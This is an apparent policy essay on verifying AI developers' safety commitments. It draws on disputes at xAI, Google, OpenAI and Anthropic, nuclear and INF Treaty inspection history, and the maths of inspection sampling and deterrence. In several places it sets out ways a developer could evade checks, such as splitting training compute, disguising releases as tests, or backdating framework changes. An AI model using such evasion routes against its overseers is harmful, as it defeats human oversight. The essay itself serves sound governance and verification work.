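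Gallagher described two similar arguments at other companies in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, so both are a critic's accounts. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

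The other case involved Google, which had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. In February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied. It later said it had also run further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new safety document. Gallagher inferred that the updated Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is plausible but unproven.

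### Definitions by function

A definition by function depends on what a model can do and who can use it, whatever the developer calls it. SB 53 defines deployment this way but is less strict about updates. A developer must publish a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but according to AGORA's copy of the law, the developer describes in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial enough.

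A stricter rule could require a new report from the evaluator whenever a model scores at least ten points higher on an agreed test than the last version the evaluator examined. Deep Think scored more than 53 points higher, so Google would have needed a new report regardless of which model Deep Think ran on. Comparing each version with the last one examined also prevents a developer from avoiding a report by splitting a large improvement into a series of small updates.

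However, routine improvements can also trigger the commitment. A developer that made a ten-point improvement every month and waited four weeks for each report would spend most of the year waiting. A higher threshold would reduce the delay, but dangerous updates might then escape review more often.

Function can't settle every argument about wording. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and a commitment could adopt the same rule. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to apply the misalignment safeguards until it changed its framework. But a developer that expected to lose every argument over unclear language would have a reason to promise less.

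### Dividing the work between stages or companies

A compute trigger can fail if a developer divides its training into stages. Suppose the developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 5 × 10^25 to improve it. Neither stage reaches the threshold of 10^26, but together they total 1.2 × 10^26.

SB 53 counts both stages together, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, so it covers a developer that does both itself.

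An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, might have missed this model. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill had a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning, but that threshold applied only to models that were already covered. The later training in the example is well above the threshold, but it probably would not have counted because the original model was too small to be covered.

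SB 53 is less clear when two companies divide the work. Suppose a parent company does the initial training, its subsidiary does the rest, and only their combined computing power meets the threshold. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on a model. It adds affiliates together when it measures revenue but does not mention them when it measures computing power. A court might treat the two companies as one, particularly if the parent directed the work. If the court read the definition literally, though, neither company would be a frontier developer, even though the finished model would be a frontier model.

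The legislature could fix this by adding up compute across affiliates as well. It will soon have a chance to, because the California Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify whom the law covers.

Adding up compute across affiliates would reduce the freedom of a subsidiary that makes its own decisions, since work elsewhere in the group could bring it under the law. The companies would also have to share records of their training. These burdens seem reasonable for companies under common control but would be much harder to justify for unrelated ones. Suppose a start-up used 10^22 operations to adapt another company's model, which had taken 2 × 10^26 to train. Adding up everyone's compute would make the start-up a frontier developer, though it had contributed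 only about one part in 20,000 of the total.

A rule limited to affiliates would still miss two independent companies that divided the training by contract. The law could cover companies that act together under an agreement, but the regulator would then have to examine many ordinary business partnerships.

The release promise needs its own version of the rule, because a developer could pass a finished model to an affiliate that never made the promise. The promise should bind every affiliate that receives the model, and the developer should have to impose the same condition on any outsider it gives the weights to. This would make the model harder to license or sell.

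### Hiding a release among tests

SB 53 doesn't treat giving a model to outsiders mainly for testing as deployment, but the limits of this exception are unclear. Companies often give customers early access to a product, and those customers may use it for real work while also reporting faults. As more customers join and start paying, the test looks much more like a release.

Unlike a developer that switched to internal use, one that disguised a sale as a test would break the release promise. The freedom to run tests would help it hide the sale, because the regulator could not easily pick it out among dozens of genuine evaluations.

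One remedy is to require the developer to keep a register of everyone outside the company who has access to an unreleased model, with the purpose of the access and any payment, and to tell the regulator when a test grows or changes its purpose. California's SB 53 already requires something similar for internal use. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from that use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

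The law also helps investigators examine what a company leaves out of its published documents. A developer may redact its safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it must generally describe and justify each redaction, and it must keep the full text for five years.

A register would leave the developer free to run any genuine test, but keeping it would take staff time and might reveal product plans to officials or, after a leak, to competitors. The parties could exempt tests with fewer than, say, 50 people, which would leave out small research projects but still cover large commercial trials. The register would also have to be complete, and checking that is much harder than checking that its entries are true.

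### OpenAI's two frameworks

A developer that can rewrite its commitment doesn't need to find a way around it. It can even leave the old promise in place and move its legal duty to a weaker document.

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it needs under the EU's Code of Practice. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. But since then, SB 53's duty to comply with a published framework has applied to the newer document.

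Not For Private Gain called the new framework a "watered-down version" of the old one and listed several differences between them.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| **A model reaches "critical" capability** | OpenAI stops developing it further | No equivalent rule |
| **Outside experts** | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit" their input |
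| **Safety Advisory Group** | Decides whether models have crossed thresholds and whether safeguards are sufficient | Not given this responsibility |
| **Internal use** | Covered | Mostly not covered |

Under the new framework, OpenAI still will not deploy a covered model if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable, unless it adds enough protection to bring the risk down. But OpenAI could meet the framework's provision on outside experts without consulting any, so a promise to wait for an evaluator's report would have to appear elsewhere.

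OpenAI gives a reasonable explanation for having two documents. The Preparedness Framework is supposed to advance the science of managing severe risks and to change as the company's practices change. It also uses its own definition of catastrophic risk and does not depend on the law's compute thresholds. If every sentence in it could lead to a penalty, the company might delete the most ambitious ones.

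The split nevertheless makes the voluntary promises harder to enforce. Someone who made the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation today would have to show that the newer framework requires the missing safeguard, and that framework covers internal use only where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI also describes most of its thresholds for loss of control as exploratory. The attorney general might still have a case under SB 53's ban on misleading statements if OpenAI falsely claimed to be following the Preparedness Framework.

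Anthropic had already done something similar. According to Gallagher, it published a separate compliance framework just before SB 53 took effect, which listed levels of risk but attached no binding precautions to them. Anthropic's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a version that dropped this promise. Anthropic (2026) said the revision was meant to keep what had worked, improve what hadn't and make its decisions more transparent.

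Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was competition. The overall risk depends on what every frontier developer does, so a pause by one company might only leave it behind. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason, which Gallagher quoted. He thought the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that a model lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them could force a very expensive slowdown. He didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result, but his argument shows that a company that can't revise a strict promise has more reason to reclassify the model instead.

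The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

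Anthropic has the better case on the wording, since it used a power it had openly reserved. Still, anyone who relied on the pledge lost its protection as soon as the company decided keeping it was too burdensome. A less drastic change would have been to suspend the pledge only while a rival without similar rules was close to building a more capable model, as in the escape clause the Carnegie Endowment suggested for early commitments.

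### How much revision goes unannounced

Anthropic announced the end of its pledge, and newspapers reported it, but smaller changes are easier to miss. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tried to measure how many of these smaller changes companies disclose. Zhu collected the public safety frameworks of twelve developers and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from the seven that had published more than one.

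For each pair, Zhu matched the commitments in the older version with those in the newer one. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, strength, consequence, responsible party or level of disclosure. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

Companies had published such an account for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes. On a strict reading, 252 of these changes (64 percent) were silent, including 134 where the company named the commitment or its general type but didn't say what had happened to it. A lenient reading counts only the 118 changes (30 percent) that the company didn't mention even in general terms. The other four pairs all came from xAI, which had published no account of its revisions.

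Google DeepMind had set a threshold at AI that could substantially speed up research compared with the 2020–2024 rate, for example by doubling it. The new version referred only to "historical rates" and dropped the example of doubling. The company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Of the 86 material changes in Anthropic's February revision, 58 were silent on the strict reading and 27 on the lenient one.

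Across all 12 pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to a less binding place. That share overstates the trend because it leaves out 173 new commitments. With those included, just under half of all changes were weakenings. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, they made 70 percent of weakenings silently, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings.

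The exact percentages are uncertain. Claude models made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, did the first round of classification and all the independent checks. Zhu, who had designed the rules and held the hypothesis, settled the disputed cases, and no other person classified the changes. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. The strict rate also fell from 64 to 49 percent when Zhu grouped the commitments by section. The study didn't compare these rates with those for other kinds of regulated documents, so it is unclear whether they are unusual. Companies may also have made silent changes without meaning to hide anything.

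The lenient figure is safer to rely on because it does not depend on the distinction that was hardest for the models. Even by that figure, someone who trusted the companies' accounts would have missed nearly a third of the changes.

### Notice and delay

Existing rules require developers to explain their revisions but not to list every change. SB 53 requires a justification within 30 days of a material modification. The EU's Code requires signatories to log how and why the framework changed and to give the Commission's AI Office each update within five business days. A company can satisfy either rule with a general statement, for example that it has made its safeguards more flexible.

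Zhu proposes that developers list each material change and its direction. A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, would also satisfy the proposal. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the February one. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced, the markings showed all five material changes, two of which the company's written accounts did not identify.

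An itemized list of changes restricts the developer very little, because the developer can still change whatever it likes. The list takes some work to prepare and draws attention to every weakening, which might discourage the developer from removing a rule that no longer makes sense. But the list can't stop the developer from weakening a promise just before breaking it.

A delay in publication can defeat a commitment. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new version. On the face of it, a company could drop the evaluator's report from its framework on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the new framework four weeks later. It would have to publish a report on the model by Tuesday, stating how far outside evaluators had been involved. The public might notice the change from that report, but the model would already be on sale.

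Suppose instead that any weakening took effect 90 days after the developer published it, while improvements applied at once. Dropping the promise would no longer speed up a release planned for the following week. The regulator would have three months to object, negotiate or use its other powers, and rivals would learn of the change before they had to respond to it.

The drawback is that the developer must keep a mistaken promise for longer. If the promise turned out to be unnecessary, the company would lose three months to competitors that had promised nothing. The commitment could let the regulator approve urgent changes sooner, but that would not have solved Anthropic's problem, because a company worried about its rivals needs a promise that depends on what they do.

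A long delay on revisions also makes developers more cautious about what they promise. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a weaker document to meet their legal duties, even though SB 53 lets them revise it at any time. They would probably promise even less if they had to wait to revise it. The delay should therefore apply only to the bound decision, such as waiting for the evaluator's report, and leave the developer free to revise the rest of its framework.

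## What verification has to show

A verifier has to check that everything a party declared is true (correctness) and that the party declared everything it should have (completeness). For example, a register of everyone with access to an unreleased model could contain only true entries and still omit a customer who has access.

Suppose the developer in the running example declares that its new model scored 42 on the agreed test, below the trigger of 50, and so needs no outside report. An evaluator can check correctness by giving the same model the same test. To check completeness, the evaluator would have to establish that the developer isn't about to release a stronger version instead, and that it didn't discard an earlier run in which the model scored 55.

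### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq how much this difference matters. Under its safeguards agreement, Iraq had to declare its nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent inspectors to confirm that none had gone missing. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the inspectors concentrated on the declared material, mainly fuel for research reactors, and all of it was there. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in places they didn't visit, including buildings at the same complex as the reactors.

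The press had speculated for years about secret nuclear work in Iraq, but the IAEA had no hard information. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council's ceasefire terms gave inspectors much wider powers. One inspector later called these "dream conditions" in *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards*, an interview published by the US government laboratory PNNL. The inspectors still relied on national governments for leads on where to look. In 1991, the IAEA reported that on their sixth inspection they had found documents proving that Iraq was well advanced in developing a nuclear weapon.

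The routine checks had still made it riskier for Iraq to build a bomb from its declared reactor fuel. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from that fuel and turn it into metal by April 1991. Air raids stopped the work in January. The IAEA concluded that the plan would have involved a "readily detectable violation". Iraq went ahead anyway, perhaps hoping to finish before anyone could respond, so checks also have to detect a violation early enough for others to act.

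The IAEA's board decided that existing agreements already gave the agency the right and the duty to verify that states' declarations were complete, but inspectors needed better tools. The Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that states accept separately, requires them to declare more of their nuclear activities and give inspectors access to more places at short notice. If a state has fully carried out both agreements, the IAEA can draw conclusions about undeclared as well as declared material.

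The agency words its findings accordingly. For 78 states that had a safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol in force, it concluded only that declared material had remained in peaceful use in 2006, according to a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute. It reached the same conclusion about Iran's declared material, but could make no progress in determining whether Iran's declarations were complete.

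Cooperation makes it easier to check whether a declaration is complete, but doesn't prove that it is. When South Africa volunteered in 1993 that it had built nuclear weapons, it had already dismantled its seven devices in secret, according to Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections. The inspectors could not count the devices, so they had to judge from what was left whether there had been an eighth. In Iraq, the IAEA had no major disarmament questions left by December 1998, but according to the Acronym Institute it was still unsure how far Iraq had got with weapon design and how much foreign help Iraq had received.

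No inspector can search everywhere, so evidence of completeness is usually indirect. One method is to account for a scarce ingredient. If inspectors know how much uranium entered a plant and can find nearly all of it, too little is missing to make a bomb. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar argument for AI, in which a data centre's operator accounts for its chips' computing time and shows that too little is unexplained for a forbidden training run. Both methods work only if the verifier knows about all the uranium or chips. Tips from employees, customers and intelligence agencies can reveal what the verifier has missed, but the verifier can't control when they arrive.

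### A banned missile beside a permitted one

A narrow commitment creates a further problem because it still allows activities that closely resemble the prohibited ones. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. But the Soviet Union could keep making the SS-25, a longer-range missile, at its plant in Votkinsk, where it had once assembled SS-20s.

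American inspectors had to make sure that a canister supposedly carrying an SS-25 missile did not contain an SS-20. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the main differences were that the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and that the second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

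Up to 30 inspectors lived beside the plant and watched its gate day and night. They could patrol the fence but not enter the plant. The Soviets had to give at least 30 minutes' notice before any railcar 14 metres or longer reached the gate, and declare whether the railcar held a missile at least as large and heavy as an SS-20. The two governments agreed on this procedure in the December 1989 *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces.

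| Railcar leaving the plant | What happened at the gate |
|---|---|
| **Shorter than 14 metres** | Inspectors measured it and let it pass |
| **14 metres or longer, declared to hold no such missile** | Inspectors looked inside, and the Soviets had to show that any large container held no SS-20 |
| **Declared to hold such a missile** | Inspectors measured the canister and X-rayed part of the missile |

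Eight times a year, the inspectors could also choose a canister and have the Soviets open it. They could then look at the missile and measure its second stage without removing it.

The treaty put much of the burden of proof on the party under inspection. Under the inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, if a railcar held a container big enough for an SS-20, the Soviets had to show that there wasn't one inside. The Federation also quotes Colonel George Connell, one of the American commanders, telling a reporter that "it's up to the Soviets to prove otherwise". A regulator could likewise require a developer that describes a widely used product as a test to prove that it is one.

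The memorandum also specified who bore the risk when a check couldn't be carried out. If the X-ray machine broke down and the Americans couldn't repair it within four hours, the railcar could leave without a scan. But if the Soviets or events outside anyone's control had caused the fault, the railcar had to wait. A deadline for reviewing an AI model needs a similar rule. Otherwise, a developer could use up the regulator's 30 days by delaying access.

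### The dispute over the X-ray machine

The X-ray machine, called CargoScan, was not ready when inspections began in July 1988. The Americans declared it operational in February 1990, but the Soviets disagreed. On March 1, a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviets refused to let it be scanned. Both sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building at the gate while their governments discussed what to do.

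On March 9, the Soviets announced that the railcar would leave. They opened the canister at the Americans' request but would not allow a scan. Two more missiles left unscanned after manual inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the procedure. The machine was in use by the end of the month.

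The Soviets wanted to stop the machine from photographing more of the missile than it needed to establish the dimensions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990). Justin Lifflander, an American inspector, recalled in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviets also worried about what the X-rays might do to the missile's solid fuel. The delay also exposed the plant to fines for late delivery, which its managers told the Americans had reached $27,000.

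The missile in the opened canister appeared to be an SS-25. Lifflander wrote that the United States classed the incident as an "ambiguity" instead of a violation. The category was sensible because the Soviets had refused a check the Americans believed they were entitled to, but nobody had found a banned missile. In a case like this, a regulator that could only declare a developer compliant or in breach would have to overstate what it knew.

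The same newspaper report described another dispute that no check at the gate could have resolved. East Germany turned out to have 24 SS-23s, a Soviet missile that the treaty also banned. Moscow replied that it no longer owned them because it had transferred them before the treaty took effect, and East Germany had never joined the treaty. If that was true, the Soviet declaration may have been correct and complete under the treaty's terms, even though the missiles still existed. A developer that had given a model to an affiliate before making the release promise could use a similar defence.

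Years later, the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a different weapon, a ground-launched cruise missile called the 9M729. Russia denied it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), the evidence the Americans gave Russia included the names of companies that worked on the missile and the coordinates of its tests. The right to keep inspectors at Votkinsk had lasted at most 13 years, and even a perfect record there could not have revealed a missile built somewhere else.

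### Access and secrecy

The Soviet objections to the X-ray machine were reasonable, because the image that would prove compliance could also reveal how to build or defeat one of the country's best missiles. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*. A state may believe that the openness it needs to prove compliance will make it less secure. AI developers have a similar problem, because an inspector who can examine everything could leak a model's weights, its training methods or customers' data.

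The agreement at Votkinsk reduced the conflict by limiting what the inspectors could see. They could image the 307-centimetre cylindrical part of the SS-25's second stage, plus 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other. This was enough to measure the stage and allow for some uncertainty about the missile's position. The Soviets could shield the rest. The Soviets placed radiation detectors on the railcar to check where the beam had gone. If the image covered too much, the inspectors had to erase it while the Soviets watched, and try again.

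The inspected side also needed to trust the inspectors' equipment. At other sites, inspectors used radiation detectors. The memorandum required the inspecting side to bring three, and the inspected side chose one to buy and examine. The inspecting side did not know in advance which one the inspected side would choose, so hiding spying equipment in any of them was risky.

A developer and an evaluator could agree on similar limits. If the commitment depends only on whether a model scored above 50, the evaluator might tell the regulator only whether it did. The evaluator also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that saw them in advance could train the model to answer them. The two might therefore have to run the test on a system they both trust, where neither can copy the other's material.

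However, limited access works best when the parties know which fact separates a breach from permitted activity. At Votkinsk, the length of the missile's second stage was enough to tell them apart. A dangerous model may differ from a harmless one in ways that nobody anticipated when the parties agreed what the evaluator could see. The agreement should therefore let the evaluator ask for more access if the first result is unclear, as the Americans could ask to have a canister opened.

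### How many checks are enough

Before the X-ray machine worked, the inspectors depended heavily on their right to open eight canisters a year. If the plant shipped 80 missiles a year and one was an SS-20, eight random openings would have a 10 percent chance of finding it. If ten were SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would be 67 percent. Scanning every missile meant that detection no longer depended on which canisters the inspectors opened.

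More generally, suppose a fraction *f* of a large number of items is in breach. One random check misses the breach with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* checks all miss it with probability of about (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one breach is therefore about

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 1 percent of items are in breach, 300 checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99^300). For the same chance, a verifier needs 29 checks if 10 percent of items are in breach, and almost 3,000 if 0.1 percent are. The number of checks needed is roughly 3 divided by the fraction of items in breach.

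Sampling is therefore better at detecting repeated breaches than a single one. If a developer makes 1,000 training runs and only one is forbidden, checking 300 at random has a 30 percent chance of including it. To have a 95 percent chance, a verifier would have to check 950. When one breach could be catastrophic, it makes more sense to examine every large run than to sample from runs of all sizes.

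The formula also assumes that a check always recognizes a breach. If it recognizes only half of them, the 300 checks in the earlier example have a 78 percent chance of finding a breach instead of 95 percent. The verifier also has to choose the items, because a developer that picked which records to show would naturally pick good ones.

More checks can't make up for an incomplete list. If the breach lies outside the declared items, sampling them has no chance of finding it, whether the verifier checks 300 or all of them. If a regulator thinks a cheating developer is equally likely to hide a breach among its declared runs or outside them, sampling declared runs alone gives the regulator at most a 50 percent chance of finding it. A developer that knew the regulator sampled only declared runs would always hide the breach outside them.

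### When a check deters

A verifier can deter breaches without catching every one, as long as the developer expects to lose more than it gains by cheating. Let *d* be the chance of detection, *g* the developer's gain from cheating and *P* the penalty if it is caught.

If the developer keeps its gain even when caught, cheating is worth *g* − *dP* on average, so deterrence requires *dP* to be greater than *g*. If the developer loses the gain when caught, cheating is worth (1 − *d*)*g* − *dP* on average, so deterrence requires *d* to be greater than *g*/(*g* + *P*).

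Suppose an early release would earn the developer an extra $100 million. The table compares a $1 million penalty, SB 53's maximum for one violation, with a $600 million penalty, close to what the EU could impose on a very large company.

| | Penalty of $1 million | Penalty of $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer keeps the gain** | No chance of detection is high enough | Detection above 16.7 percent |
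| **Developer loses the gain** | Detection above 99.0 percent | Detection above 14.3 percent |

With the small penalty, even certain detection won't deter a developer that keeps its profits, because it would pay $1 million and still be $99 million ahead. Taking away the gain makes deterrence possible, but only if the verifier catches almost every violation. With the large penalty, a fairly weak verifier is enough to deter violations.

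Detection also has to lead to a penalty. If a verifier has a 50 percent chance of finding a breach, and the authority then has a 20 percent chance of suing and winning, the developer faces a 10 percent chance of punishment. That is too low to deter a breach, even with the $600 million penalty. A court could raise the smaller penalty by counting several violations, but if the combined chance of detection and punishment were 50 percent and the developer kept its gain, the court would have to count more than 200 violations to deter the breach.

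*P* can include lost customers and damage to the developer's reputation as well as fines, so a small legal penalty might deter more than the table indicates. But the calculation includes only the developer's gains and losses. A release that earns the developer $100 million could cause billions of dollars in damage to other people. Where the harm would be irreversible, a regulator should want to catch the breach before the release, even if the penalty would deter most companies.

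### False alarms from permitted activity

Because a narrow commitment permits so much, false alarms can also overwhelm a verifier. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 permitted training runs and one forbidden run. An automated check has a sensitivity of 90 percent, meaning it flags 90 percent of forbidden runs, and it wrongly flags 1 percent of permitted ones. It would flag about ten permitted runs along with the one forbidden run it is likely to catch.

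On average, the check flags 0.9 forbidden runs and 10 permitted ones, so only about one flag in twelve is right. A regulator that treated every flag as a breach would nearly always be accusing the developer unfairly, but ignoring the flags would mean missing the forbidden run as well.

This result depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If the check wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of permitted runs, nearly half of the flags would be right. The regulator could also apply a second check, as accurate as the first, to the flagged runs. If the two checks made mistakes independently, 89 percent of the runs flagged by both would be forbidden, but the share of forbidden runs missed would rise from 10 to 19 percent. A smaller share of the flags would be right if both checks wrongly flagged the same unusual but harmless kind of run.

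Follow-up checks take the developer's time and can expose its secrets, so a regulator should start with the least intrusive one. Soviet inspectors did this under the INF Treaty at the American plant in Magna, Utah, where they had the matching right to watch the exits. Between 400 and 500 vehicles came and went every week. If the inspectors had wrongly suspected 1 percent of 450 vehicles a week, they would have had more than 200 false alarms a year. They first checked whether a vehicle was big enough to hold the part they were looking for, and most were not.

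The parties can also choose a visible feature that distinguishes permitted activity from prohibited activity. The two governments agreed that inspectors at a former SS-20 launcher factory could tell those launchers from others by counting axles, since an SS-20 launcher had six. A developer could similarly agree to do all its largest permitted training runs at one site, so that a large run anywhere else would be suspicious in itself. The developer would lose some flexibility, but it might prefer that to frequent investigations.

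A broader ban can therefore be easier to verify than a narrow one. If the treaty had banned the SS-25 too, any missile of that size leaving Votkinsk would have been a breach, and nobody would have needed to X-ray its second stage. Both countries would have lost the right to monitor the plants if, after the treaty's second year, the Soviet Union had gone 12 months without assembling missiles that resembled the banned ones. To keep a missile they valued, the Soviets had to accept American inspectors at the plant's gate.

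### Inspection games

In practice, the detection probability depends on how often the regulator chooses to inspect, and the developer takes this into account when deciding whether to cheat. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

Suppose an inspection costs the regulator $2 million and always finds any breach in time to prevent harm. An undetected breach earns the developer $100 million and causes $200 million in harm, which the regulator counts as its own loss. A developer caught in breach loses that gain and pays $600 million. Each cell gives the developer's payoff first and the regulator's second, in millions of dollars.

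| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
| **Cheat** | −600, −2 | 100, −200 |

In the only equilibrium, the regulator randomizes whether to inspect and the developer randomizes whether to comply. If the regulator always inspected, the developer would comply, and the regulator would be wasting its money. But if it stopped inspecting, the developer would cheat, and the regulator would want to start again.

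The regulator must inspect one time in seven (14.3 percent), the same threshold as in the deterrence calculation, to make cheating and complying equally attractive to the developer. An inspection costs $2 million and would prevent $200 million in harm if the developer were cheating, so the developer must cheat 1 percent of the time for an inspection to be just worth its cost.

In this equilibrium, a larger penalty reduces how often the regulator has to inspect, but not how often the developer cheats. If the penalty fell to $1 million, the regulator would have to inspect 99 percent of the time, but the developer would still cheat 1 percent of the time. To reduce cheating, the regulator needs cheaper inspections. If each one cost $1 million, the developer would cheat only 0.5 percent of the time.

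A real company probably doesn't choose at random whether to break a promise, but the model shows why an inspector should be unpredictable. Unpredictability matters even more when the number of inspections is limited. If the Americans at Votkinsk had opened all eight canisters by the spring, the Soviets would have known that there would be no more openings until the next treaty year. Until the X-ray machine was ready, the inspectors would then have had only measurements from outside. They did better to keep at least one opening in reserve.

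The regulator can also do better by publicly binding itself to inspect 15 percent of releases, chosen at random. The developer would then lose $5 million on average by cheating, so it would always comply. The regulator would spend an average of $300,000 per release, compared with an expected loss of $2 million without the commitment. If the regulator wasn't sure how much the developer stood to gain, it would have to set the rate higher. For example, if the gain were $200 million instead of $100 million, it would have to inspect more than a quarter of releases.

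Inspections are hard to keep up once they work. A regulator that finds nothing for five years will be tempted to spend the money elsewhere, and a developer that notices the drop in inspections can start to cheat. The law could prevent this by setting a minimum inspection rate and requiring the regulator to publish how many inspections it carried out, without revealing which releases it will inspect next.

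## Verifying how computing power is used

Suppose a developer promises to give the regulator 30 days' notice before the training of any model exceeds 10^26 operations. It doesn't need permission, and it doesn't have to tell anyone about training below that level. The regulator can easily check whether it received a notice, but it is hard to establish that the developer didn't carry out a large training run without reporting it.

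A run of that size takes about 27.8 million chip-hours on chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second. A developer with 100,000 such chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, so one secret run would use only 3.2 percent of them. To rule it out, a verifier has to account for about 97 percent of the chips' time that year. The share is about 68 percent for a developer with 10,000 chips and 99.7 percent for one with a million.

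The verifier also has to add up the gaps across years. If 2 percent of the time on 100,000 chips went unexplained every year, the developer would have 35 million chip-hours unaccounted for after two years, more than enough for a secret run.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately. New chips could also report their approximate location, based on how quickly they get replies from servers in known places. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its reports.

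The chip count limits how much computation the developer could have done. A developer with 3,000 chips of this kind could not reach 10^26 operations within a year, so the regulator would need no further checks for that year. The regulator learns how many chips the developer has and where they are, but not what they run.

The main weakness is unlisted chips. Infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, but a developer might spread its training over many smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Tracking is harder for chips sold before anyone kept records. The rules also have to specify which chips count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify and enforce international agreements, covers specialized AI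 chips and leaves open whether a party could also use consumer graphics cards to break an agreement.

### Declaring the work

The developer then declares how it used its chips. For each large job, it records the chips and hours, the program, the data, the model it started from and the number of operations. The regulator needs to know the starting model so that it can add up stages of training that each fall below the threshold.

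A developer's declaration of how it used its computing power gives the verifier specific claims to test, but doesn't prove them. The developer can keep the model's weights, code and data until someone checks them.

Exempting small jobs would keep the records manageable, although many small jobs can add up to a large one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests leaving a buffer, for example by setting the limit for each type of check at half the amount the overall rule is meant to catch. The declaration also has to cover work that isn't AI, such as physics simulations. A verifier that can't check this work could ask the developer to move it to other kinds of chips.

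### Fixing the records

A developer that expected an inspection could rewrite its records. To rule this out, it can send the regulator a hash of each record on the day it creates the record. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the code, so the contents stay secret until the regulator asks for the file. Changing the file changes the code, so the regulator can then compute the hash again and check whether the developer has altered anything. But this check can't reveal whether a record was false from the start, or whether the developer left a computing job out of its records.

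*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that gives the developer less control over what goes into the record. Devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world would hash the data passing in and out. An auditor could later pick hashes at random and require the developer to produce the original data for checking.

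The auditor would receive only hashes. Optical splitters would let the developer see everything the device sent to the auditor, so neither side would have to trust a processor that the other had supplied. The developer would have to store the original data, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that storing usage data costs about 0.01 percent as much as processing it with a large model, or less.

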